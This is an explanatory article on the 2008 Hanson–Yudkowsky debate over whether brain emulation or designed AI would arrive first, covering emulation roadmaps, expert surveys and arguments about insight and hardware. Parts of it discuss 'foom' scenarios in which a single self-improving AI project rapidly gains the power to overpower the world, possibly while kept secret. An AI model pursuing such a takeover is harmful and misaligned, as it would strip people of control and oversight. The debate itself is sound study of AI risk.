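# Brain emulation or designed AI: the 2008 dispute over which would come first

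## The two routes and what was agreed in 2008

Whole brain emulation and hand-coded artificial intelligence are two proposed ways of building a machine that can do the mental work of a human. In whole brain emulation, engineers scan a particular brain in enough detail that a computer model of it behaves as the original would. In hand-coded AI, programmers write the algorithms that produce intelligence, without copying any particular brain. In November and December 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how machine intelligence would arrive. Hanson thought emulation would probably succeed first, and Yudkowsky thought hand-coding would. They spent more of the debate on whether one project could improve its machine so quickly that it could overpower the rest of the world.

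### The debate and the people in it

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. Before that he worked in AI, from 1984 to 1993 according to the magazine Reason. Yudkowsky was at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worked on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose ultimate values lead it to treat people well however powerful it becomes. Carl Shulman, who later wrote a paper on emulations for the same institute, contributed two guest posts and many comments. The economist James Miller wrote another guest post.

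The main series ran from 12 November to 15 December. It began with Hanson asking readers to imagine a company that improves its own tools until it can take over the world. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) dates the whole dispute from June 2008, because the two had already traded posts on the subject that summer. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the contributors' own comments on them. The two wrote fast, often replying within a day or two, and Yudkowsky excused one early summary of his thesis by saying he was rushed. As a result, some of the vocabulary changes from post to post. A few of the numbers are one man's guesses about the other's opinion.

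The debate continued after 2008, with a live rematch in 2011 and further posts in 2014 and 2017, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared its standing among transhumanists, people who hope to enhance human beings through technology, to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates.

### Copying a brain

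*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard account of emulation, appeared in the same year as the debate. It defines emulation as scanning the structure of a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, the model behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A simulation reproduces the outward results of a system, while an emulation also reproduces the inner workings that produce them. For example, a program that lets a modern laptop run games written for a 1980s console is an emulator in this sense, because it imitates the console's processor and runs the games unchanged.

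Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The organisers' notice, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), described emulation as a formidable problem, but one with a well-defined goal that could apparently be reached by extrapolating existing technology. Hanson took part in the workshop and contributed to the report, according to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation.

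Liu and Writer's *how to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* divides the work into three stages, following Sandberg and Bostrom. The first is to scan the brain, recording which neurons connect to which and whatever physical features determine how each neuron responds to signals. Microscopes that can resolve single connections work on preserved tissue, usually in extremely thin slices, so the most plausible methods destroy the brain.

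Software then has to turn the scan into a model. It must trace each nerve fibre from slice to slice and find the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. It must also give every neuron and synapse numerical values that set how strongly and how quickly it responds. Some of these values may be visible in the images, but others have to come from laboratory work on how cells of a given type behave. The difficulty of emulation depends partly on how much detail the model needs, which is an open scientific question. A model that treats each neuron as a simple switch takes far less data and computing power than one that tracks the chemistry inside it.

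Finally the team runs the model on a computer, which calculates the state of every component at each instant from the states at the instant before. The computer also supplies the emulation with sights, sounds and a body, either simulated or robotic. In Sandberg's later model of when emulation might arrive, the earliest date depends on adequate scanning, adequate computing power and a project with enough money to buy that power.

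Hanson's test of success was practical. You would be able to talk to a working emulation, and the project would continue until it had one that was clearly sane and cooperative. Shulman likewise set aside whether emulations have mental states. He wrote that if they functioned enough like people, they could take a person's place in almost any cognitive task.

An emulation starts with the memories, skills and temperament of the person whose brain was scanned. Hanson called such copies "bots" in his 2008 posts and then suggested "ems". Yudkowsky accepted the new word, though he saw nothing wrong with "uploads". He grouped ems with modified humans and kept "AI" for minds that people design. In the debate, "machine intelligence" covers both ems and AI.

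### Writing the algorithms

Hanson described the other route as direct hand-coding, based on a few big insights and many little ones. Programmers need some account of what intelligence does (how it draws conclusions, learns from experience and chooses actions) that they can express in code, but they don't need a brain scanner. Hanson and Yudkowsky pictured the resulting program quite differently.

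Hanson was fond of Cyc, a project that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. Lenat's staff typed common-sense knowledge into a computer as formal statements, one at a time. They hoped that the system would eventually have enough knowledge to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson thought this a reasonable plan, and on 1 December he praised the size and scope of the project's collection. In this approach, programmers supply much of the machine's knowledge as well as its reasoning procedures.

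Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He thought intelligence was the ability to learn many things, and that a program that stored English-like sentences about Paris and France knew nothing about either. He wanted programmers to discover the general principles of learning and inference and build those into the machine. His model of such a principle was the Bayesian network, which represents what influences what in the world, with probabilities attached, so that a program can revise its beliefs when new evidence comes in. A well-designed mind would then learn from a small group of programmer-teachers and later from a huge pool of electronic data. The teaching material could be vast in Yudkowsky's approach too, but people would have written and understood the method of learning.

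He insisted that it was a dangerous defect if the builders of an AI did not know how it worked. In a post of 7 December he recounted answering "I think emphatically not" when someone asked whether he used neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

Hand-coded AI is one kind of de novo AI, which is any machine intelligence that people build without copying a particular brain. Another kind is the language model, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described in 2008. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks.

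### Takeoff, local takeoff and foom

A takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It can be fast or slow, and local or global. In a local takeoff, one project or system advances so much faster than all the others that it could overpower them. In a global takeoff, many projects advance together. A takeoff can be fast without being local. In Hanson's example, AI developers share standards and sell to real customers, and their whole industry grows very quickly without any single firm pulling far ahead.

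"Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a takeoff that is both fast and local. On 1 December he wrote that at some point in the development of AI "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around, and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. He noted that most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the locality.

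Later definitions of foom often include a cause. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, defines it as a rapid and localised rise in an AI's intelligence that occurs because the AI recursively improves itself. The AI redesigns its own algorithms, becomes better at redesigning them, and repeats the process. Yudkowsky considered this loop the most important reason to expect a foom, but he also named other possible causes, such as a program suddenly gaining far more computing power. It is therefore safer to define foom by its speed and locality alone.

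In his closing statement of positions on 11 December, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a local foom, and that projects had kept secrets for two years in the past.

They also differed over how much growth the claim involved. Hanson estimated that an AI going from unimportance to world domination in about a week would have to multiply its capability, measured by something like economic output, by more than twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of more than 1 followed by twenty zeros). Yudkowsky did not recognise the figure. He imagined some years of human effort to bring the AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude that would give it advanced nanotechnology (machinery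 that builds things molecule by molecule), and further gains after that. Hanson's summary leaves out the long, slow preparation, after which the sudden growth would start from a higher base.

### "Setting the Stage"

On 18 November, six days into the series, Hanson posted "Setting the Stage", a summary of where he believed the two of them stood. He listed seven points on which they seemed to agree. Two of these framed the debate that followed: hand-coding and emulation were both feasible approaches, and machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. Hanson added that progress up to then did not strongly suggest it would appear in the next few decades.

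The remaining points of agreement concerned the stakes and how to reason about them. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, so it was already worth studying, and some people should be working out how to make it friendly. Long historical trends offered only weak hints about the future. Mathematics and deep insight could accomplish more than curve fitting or crude analogies. Many people said silly things about the subject, but it was better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.

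Hanson wrote this list, and Yudkowsky never explicitly endorsed it. In the reply that the two chose to reprint, Yudkowsky disputes none of the seven points. He objects only that Hanson gave him too much credit, since I. J. Good had already proposed an "intelligence explosion", in which a smart machine makes itself smarter still. There is better evidence that Yudkowsky thought emulation was feasible. In his post of 7 December, otherwise a polemic against building minds that one does not understand, he accepted that duplicating a human brain part by part would eventually work, given enough time and resources.

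Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky differed "modestly" about which approach would succeed first. He favoured emulation, which his trend projections put about two to six decades away, and he took Yudkowsky to favour hand-coding. He attached no probabilities to either view, so it is unclear exactly how far apart they were.

Hanson gave numbers for what he called their largest disagreement, the chance that a single hand-coded system would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put this chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

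The second figure is Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's view, and it probably understates the gap between them. Less than two weeks later, Yudkowsky called a fast, local increase in capability "likely", which usually means a probability above 50%. The two statements describe slightly different events, since only Hanson specified that the change would come without warning. Even so, the figures differ by at least a factor of ten.

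Hanson's estimate of under 1 percent covers only the case where one hand-coded system rises suddenly and alone. It doesn't cover a takeoff shared by many AI developers, or one that began with emulations, which Hanson discussed four days later when he described a race to build the first ems. Someone could accept his estimate and still fear that a single emulation project would take over the world.

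Hanson traced both disagreements to a difference in method. He relied mainly on concepts that economists had developed to study growth and had tried out on many cases, whereas Yudkowsky, he wrote, relied on concepts of his own that few other analysts had adopted. By 7 December, when he began to wrap up, Hanson had concluded that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated locality again, live, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The motion, as Hanson reported it, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. It did not mention emulation or hand-coding. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate. Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards but discounted the result, remarking that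 contrarians usually win such events.

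## Hanson's case that brain emulation would come first

Hanson expected emulation to arrive first because it seemed to demand much less understanding than hand-coding. His argument has five steps:

1. To emulate a brain, engineers need good models of its cells and a map of their connections. They do not need a theory of intelligence.
2. The work depends on three technologies (scanning, cell models and computing power), and forecasters can project the progress of each.
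3. Those projections put a working emulation about two to six decades after 2008.
4. Experienced AI researchers thought that success with hand-coding was many decades away.
5. Emulation would therefore probably come first.

Steps 3 to 5 take up a few lines of Hanson's "Setting the Stage", in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection. He showed no calculation there and named no researchers. His two estimates overlap, because six decades also counts as "many decades", so emulation could have come second even on his own figures. That fits his remark that he and Yudkowsky differed only modestly on this point. Hanson had worked out the case for emulation years earlier, and he gathered most of his evidence about AI researchers after the debate.

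### Moving a mind to a new machine

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered what would follow if designing intelligence from scratch proved to be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. After nine years in AI research, he had the impression that it would, though he noted that many researchers disagreed. He also expected computers to match the brain's raw power before anyone could program them to think. People in 1994 could make far better use of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners had, so software evidently kept improving for decades after the hardware was ready.

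In that interval, he suggested, people might build "uploads". He compared the process to porting, which means moving a program to a different kind of computer. Engineers can port an old payroll program by replacing each instruction with an equivalent one for the new machine. They need to know what each instruction does, but they don't need to understand how the whole program calculates wages. For an upload, small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) take the place of instructions. Researchers would learn how each kind of unit responds to signals, identify all the units and connections in one brain, and simulate the whole set on a computer.

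Hanson thought that good enough models of these units exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brain states are stable against small disturbances. A model could therefore be slightly wrong about each unit and still produce the right behaviour overall. He allowed that such a model might be hard to find.

Hanson attached a condition to the comparison. The engineers don't need to know how the program works, but they must know its programming language. Programmers can look up a language in a manual, whereas neuroscientists have to discover the brain's equivalent by experiment, without knowing in advance which features of a cell matter.

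Computers are also easier to copy because engineers design them so that small variations in voltage don't affect the logic, which means that an emulator can ignore voltages. Sandberg and Bostrom call this independence between large and small scales "scale separation", and they assumed that brains have it at some level above the atom. They gave a laser as an example of a physical system that has it and a turbulent fluid as an example of one that lacks it. They wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain resembles the fluid. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of 2014 discussion notes on a book by Bostrom, the physicist Richard Jones argues that the project is hopeless because a model would have to include individual molecules.

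### Testing a model without a theory

Even if the brain has a convenient level of detail to model, a team needs some way to tell a good cell model from a bad one. A neuroscientist can stimulate a living cell and its model in the same way and compare the responses, without knowing what the surrounding circuit computes. But no model matches perfectly, so the team has to decide which errors are harmless. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's decision about what it senses, so a small error can sometimes have large effects. The team would find it hard to judge which errors matter without some idea of what the circuit is for.

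They conceded that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to recognise relevant data and test their simulations. They thought the retina was a promising place to start, partly because scientists already understood it fairly well. Emulation methods might be very hard to develop for other systems if scientists didn't know their inputs, outputs and function.

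Some of the tests they proposed need less theory. A team could simulate a piece of tissue in as much detail as possible, then simplify the model until its behaviour changes. To check the image-processing software, it could grow an artificial network on a computer, cut it into virtual slices and see whether the software recovers the known wiring. It could also train an animal before scanning its brain, then check whether the emulation shows the trained responses.

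Hanson preferred to judge the finished emulation by talking to it. In 1994 he had predicted that some "proto-uploads" would go mad because their makers had mishandled a detail such as the hormonal regulation of emotions. Conversation is a demanding test that requires no theory of intelligence, but it can be used only very late in the project. If an emulation of a hundred billion neurons produces gibberish, its makers cannot tell from the output whether the scan, the cell models or the hormones are to blame. Emulation probably needs far less theory than designing a mind, but more than the payroll engineers needed.

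Hanson also expected developers to make the first emulation several orders of magnitude cheaper by cutting corners and checking that it stayed sane. Yudkowsky objected that claiming they could make a "whole-bird emulation" vastly more efficient without knowing how the bird worked was much stronger than proposing the emulation itself. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, so developers could save a great deal by removing the excess. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that early emulations might need finer detail than later ones, since nobody would yet know which elements were essential.

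### The roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from a rough diagram of the mind's modules (level 1) to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9.

For each level, they estimated how many components a model would have and how much calculation each would need. At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain's neurons into about 10^15 small compartments. At 1,000 calculations per compartment and 10,000 time steps per second, that comes to 10^22 calculations per second. They then worked out when that much computing would become affordable, given that computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every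 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Earliest year, commodity trend | Earliest year, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | The firing of single neurons and the state of synapses | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical currents and ion concentrations within each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
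| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

Memory looked like a smaller obstacle. A level 5 model would fill about 10,000 terabytes, which they expected $1 million to buy by 2019.

Sandberg and Bostrom labelled both columns as dates for a $1 million budget, but the supercomputer dates fit the price of Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million. Under their price formula, a $1 million supercomputer would reach each level about seven years later, which moves level 5 from 2033 to 2041. With a $1 billion budget, the two trends reach level 5 in about 2030 and 2049. This still supports their overall conclusion that, if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

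The date depends much more on the required level than on the budget. Going from level 4 to level 6, the range the workshop favoured, multiplies the computing power needed by ten million. This delays the date by 25 years on the faster trend and 45 years on the slower one.

Hanson's range of two to six decades runs from 2028 to 2068, and the commodity trend also reaches level 5 in 2068. He cited the roadmap four days after giving his estimate, but he never explained how he arrived at the range.

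### From computing power to a working emulation

The dates in the table show only when a project could afford the computing power to run a model, assuming somebody had built one. Sandberg and Bostrom were also cautious about the trends. They expected problems with heat in large machines well before most of those dates, and the chip industry's plans extended only to about 2022.

Computing was nevertheless the easiest of the three technologies to forecast, because the mass market paid for its progress, while microscopy and cell modelling depended on research budgets. Sandberg and Bostrom called some tasks the hardest to forecast because few people worked on them and there was little demand for them outside brain emulation. These included scanning very large volumes of tissue and working out from an image how a synapse behaves. Brain emulation has to wait for the slowest of the three technologies,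 so a good forecast for computing gives only the earliest possible date.

A trend in scanning would not settle the question either. Workshop participants thought that a scan would need to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes could already do this, but too slowly. They also reveal little about a cell's chemical state, and nobody had shown that researchers could deduce a neuron's behaviour from its shape. For example, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons in 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons respond electrically.

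Hanson's scenario suggests that money would speed up the slow parts. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, because a cheap emulation would be worth trillions. He thought most would fail within a decade and show the others what to avoid. Sandberg and Bostrom agreed that investors might become interested, but they thought extra funding could more easily buy microscopes and computers than fill gaps in neuroscience.

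Investors would also have little evidence to guide them. One commenter in the *Superintelligence* reading group compared emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology. Lock-picking tools may improve steadily for years but give no access to the technology until they open the door. If emulation works like that, investors could learn little from early progress in scanning about how much work remained.

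### Asking researchers how far they had come

Hanson became more pessimistic about AI after the debate. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post from August 2012, he described returning to a conference on probability in AI 21 years after presenting a paper on the subject. He guessed that in twenty years his old field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. Several veterans at the conference roughly agreed when he asked them, and he continued asking experts until 2017.

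A field that covers 5 percent of the distance in 20 years needs 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years to cover all of it, so 380 years remain. The last column below shows the years remaining for each answer, calculated the same way.

| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and others | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
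| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
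| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
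| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded that, at the current rate of progress, AI probably had at least a century to go, "and maybe a great many centuries". In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of emulations, he estimated that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable machine would take longer. These estimates made his case much stronger than it had been in 2008, because if AI needed centuries, emulation could take until 2100 and still arrive first.

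AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, makes the same calculation in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* and finds a median of 372 years from 2020. Its older summary, *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), mentions only one respondent who saw acceleration, but the table on the same page now shows four, three of whom replied in 2015 or 2016.

### Whether the pessimism was good evidence

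The poll was small and informal. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, described its sample as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Grace (2015) added in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that Hanson asked his questions in conversation and that the answers matched his own opinion. He may have influenced the answers without meaning to.

In 2016 AI Impacts ran a larger survey, asking machine-learning researchers how far their areas had come since they entered them. The 107 usable answers imply a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's poll. Sixty-seven percent of respondents said progress was accelerating.

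Hanson replied that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts applied the same filter, the median rose to 142 years, though only eight respondents qualified. For researchers with less than ten years' experience, it was 24 years. Hanson thinks veterans know better how many problems remain. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that people in the 1960s had expected a machine that mastered chess to be able to do anything, because they did not appreciate how varied other tasks were. But the gap could also have arisen because most of the progress was recent, so newcomers had seen only the fast years while veterans averaged them with the slow ones. The survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations, which imply very different dates.

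Researchers also gave much shorter forecasts when asked directly for the date of human-level AI, usually 40 or 50 years. Hanson distrusted those answers, noting that people name a much later date when asked when most workers will lose their jobs, although the two events should come close together. He thought people become overconfident about things they picture only in the abstract. Donald Michie's 1972 poll gives him some support. According to AI Impacts, its median participant also expected human-level AI in about 50 years, so experts may give that figure when they just mean that it won't happen soon.

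The weakest part of Hanson's calculation is its assumption that progress is linear. Grace suggested that some respondents might expect steady exponential growth and not think of it as acceleration. If the share of the distance covered doubles every five years, a field at 5 percent reaches human level in about 22 years, compared with 380 under linear progress.

Growth in computing makes the straight line still harder to defend. Even on the roadmap's slower trend, the computing a dollar buys grows more than a thousandfold in 20 years, and AI researchers had similar growth while they covered the first 5 or 10 percent of the way. For the same conditions to continue for 372 years, computing per dollar would have to increase tenfold another 58 times. Yet Hanson's case for emulation assumes that computers able to run an entire brain will be affordable within decades. He could reply that AI lacks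 software more than hardware. In the 2019 interview he described intelligence as a large collection of fairly specialised tools, which people would have to build one by one.

This view also explains why Hanson did not expect AI to arrive unexpectedly early. He thought innovation mostly consists of many small steps, and he pointed to how citations are distributed among academic papers and to the gradual improvement of locomotives. If AI instead depended on a single discovery that might come at any time, an average wait of 200 years would still mean a 1 in 200 chance each year. He regarded AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, as a jump of a familiar size. In 2019 he still put human-level AI at least a century away.

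Hanson judged AI by how much closer machines had come to human performance, but he judged emulation by projections of the technologies it would need. Emulation had made no measurable progress in performance by 2008, since nobody had emulated even a worm, and AI was advancing quickly when judged by its inputs, because it used the same improving computers. Sandberg and Bostrom preferred to forecast emulation because its goal was well defined, whereas there was no clear measure of how far AI had left to go. That difference justifies more confidence about the date of emulation, but it gives little reason to think that AI will come later.

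## Yudkowsky's case that designed AI would come first

Yudkowsky thought people called building AI hard mainly because it confused them. He believed nobody could know its real difficulty until the confusion cleared, so he did not try to measure how far AI had come. In the 2011 debate he compared building a mind with building a star. People know why a star would be difficult to build, he said, because someone would have to gather an enormous amount of hydrogen in one place, but they have no such explanation for a mind. They try to think of a plan, come up with nothing, and conclude that the task must be very hard.

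Yudkowsky thought that intelligence works by algorithms people can understand, and that AI researchers lacked only some insights into them. With those insights, a team could build a mind on much weaker hardware than an emulation needs. Copying a brain without them would take a vast amount of scanning and computing, and greatly reducing that amount would require the same insights.

### The missing insights

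Yudkowsky thought people underestimate the brain's algorithms because they cannot observe them. People know what they are seeing, but not how their visual cortex works it out. He believed AI researchers had repeatedly made this mistake by programming in knowledge stated in words, the part of thought that people can observe, and leaving out the machinery that gives the words meaning.

Yudkowsky (2002) had already tried to describe that machinery in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Rather than look for a single equation, he divided a general intelligence into specialised processes that depend on one another, arranged on five levels: code, sensory modalities (systems for handling one kind of input, such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

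When Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks. He based this on what an encyclopedia of cognitive science covered and what it left unexplained. He said the number was "definitely not one," not a thousand, and "probably not a hundred either."

He called this estimate intuitive and hard to quantify, but offered one piece of physical evidence. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, and he considered at least 90 percent of it junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the entire body, including the brain. The brain's basic design must therefore be fairly compact, and he thought it simple compared with Windows Vista.

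This evidence limits the size of the design, but 75 megabytes can hold far more than ten ideas. The evidence also covers only what a person inherits. Adults also know a great deal from learning, and Hanson mainly objected that this knowledge matters most.

### How much hardware a mind needs

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match the power of the human brain by about 2008. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had forecast the growth of computing power well but had probably overestimated how much of it a mind needs. On 2 December 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. He said this guess had "no real numbers behind it".

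Yudkowsky began with the slowness of neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor of the time performed about two billion steps a second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that any process the brain runs in real time must take fewer than a hundred steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel activity consisted of looking up stored results, because the brain had no time to calculate them. A fast processor could do the calculation and might need less computing power in total. He also saw no reason why evolution, which works by small modifications to whatever already exists, should have produced an efficient design.

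His guess is far below the figures for emulation. A desktop computer in 2008 performed some tens of billions of calculations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4, which tracks the firing of single neurons, requires 10^18, at least ten million times as many. If Yudkowsky was right, emulation had to wait for better computers, but designed AI could arrive as soon as somebody had the right ideas.

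However, the guess is about what a good design could achieve. Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere in the debate that the amount of hardware needed depends on how smart the builders are. The first team to succeed might understand intelligence only partly and need a much larger machine. His argument about hardware therefore depends on his argument about insight.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Yudkowsky compared brain emulation to building a flying machine by copying a bird. Someone who knows only that birds fly has to copy the whole animal, because any feature might be essential, but someone who understands lift can build an aeroplane, which produces lift without flapping its wings. Similarly, a designed AI would have to do the same kind of work as the brain's circuits, but it wouldn't need anything resembling a neuron.

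The analogy with flight explains why copying a brain might be unnecessary, but not which method would succeed first. Engineers understood lift well enough to build aeroplanes long before anyone could copy a bird cell by cell. That happened because understanding lift was the easier problem, and understanding a brain may not be easier than copying one.

Yudkowsky made a more specific argument against Hanson's hope of much cheaper emulations. He thought anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would have to understand its software well enough to write an AI from scratch. They could also use that understanding to make the emulation smarter. By the time emulations were cheap, then, people would also know how to build designed AI.

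The roadmap partly supports Hanson's answer about removing excess detail. If the first emulation tracked small molecules (level 6) and its makers then found that level 4 was enough, they could cut the computing required by a factor of ten million without learning how the person thinks. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for further reductions, which would require changing the mind's own procedures. In either case, an emulation that needed a lot of computing could still come before any designed AI.

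Yudkowsky also thought the brain was a poor design to copy. In 2011 he pointed to the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a simple rule. Many choose wrongly, despite having billions of neurons. He thought a well-designed mind would avoid such faults. When he made a similar point in 2008, Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

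### Borrowing from the brain

Research on emulation could help designed AI arrive first by leading to neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms found in the brain without reproducing any one brain. Bostrom developed this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

To emulate a brain, scientists must study how its cells and circuits respond and how they change with experience. They may discover some of the brain's learning methods along the way. An AI developer could put such a method into a program immediately and use ordinary engineering for everything else, while the emulation team would still have to scan and model the rest of the brain. Hanson himself said in 2011 that an emulation is worthless until it is accurate enough to work, whereas a designer can benefit from a single discovery.

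This argument depends on how much neuroscientists would learn while working toward emulation. Hanson's comparison with porting software implies that they could learn what each component does without understanding the whole, which would give AI developers little to borrow. But Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that emulation needs some functional understanding. The more it needs, the more likely somebody is to build a neuromorphic AI before the emulation is finished.

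Which would come first also depends on how the brain is organised. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a later essay, compares the theory that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised modules to the theory that the brain is mainly a general-purpose learning system. The essay argues that these theories imply different routes to human-level AI and give neuroscience a different value. If the brain relies on one general method of learning, discovering that method could bring AI developers much closer to human-level AI. If it relies on hundreds of separate mechanisms, they would have to discover many of them, and copying the whole brain looks more attractive.

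AI research can also help emulation. One reader of Yudkowsky's posts mentioned a new paper that used statistical learning to infer hidden states from the firing of a songbird's neurons, and thought such methods would help emulation developers take shortcuts.

A neuromorphic AI would count as designed AI, so Yudkowsky would be right about the order if one arrived before brain emulation. But its builders might have copied mechanisms from the brain without understanding them, and he strongly opposed building AI that way.

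### Neural networks and evolution

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, his post of 7 December 2008, Yudkowsky criticised five popular proposals for creating AI:

- running the best available neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain
- waiting for intelligence to emerge from a sufficiently complex internet
- programming in a very large number of common-sense facts
- duplicating a human brain part by part
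- evolving an AI through simulated natural selection.

He thought all five appealed to people because they seemed not to require understanding intelligence. He accepted that both evolution and copying a brain would eventually work, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon.

One of Yudkowsky's objections was that people who don't understand a method have little reason to expect it to succeed. He compared them to alchemists, who memorised what they could do with acid but did not know that they lacked chemistry. He wrote that supporters of neural networks had spent years criticising logic-based AI but could not explain step by step how their own systems would produce intelligence either.

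His other objection was that such an AI would be dangerous. This is a reason to avoid the method, but it doesn't make the method less likely to succeed first. Yudkowsky seems to have recognised this, since four days later he wrote that the default outcome was a dangerous AI "built by researchers with shallow insights". So he didn't assume that the winning team would understand intelligence as well as he wanted.

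Yudkowsky also did not reject machine learning in general. When a reader told him that serious researchers had moved on from the old enthusiasm for neural networks to statistical learning, he answered that he liked statistical learning because its developers could often say what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits.

Other readers doubted that insight was so important. One expected it to play a small part in AI, alongside a lot of "parameter tweaking" that nobody understood. Another argued that Yudkowsky underestimated simulated evolution, because programs that combine the features of two parents search much faster than programs that rely on mutation alone. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth.

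Four years later, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, reposted the essay for discussion. A reader called buybuydandavis raised the most direct objection, that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that outperformed other methods even though people did not understand them. Language models have since made this objection much stronger.

### Architecture or knowledge

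Hanson answered the argument from insight by saying that most of a mind's power comes from what it knows. He distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small pieces it can gain or lose separately). He thought minds, like most complicated things, improve mainly by accumulating content.

Hanson's example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had many of the right ideas decades early but did not become extraordinarily productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and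 users.

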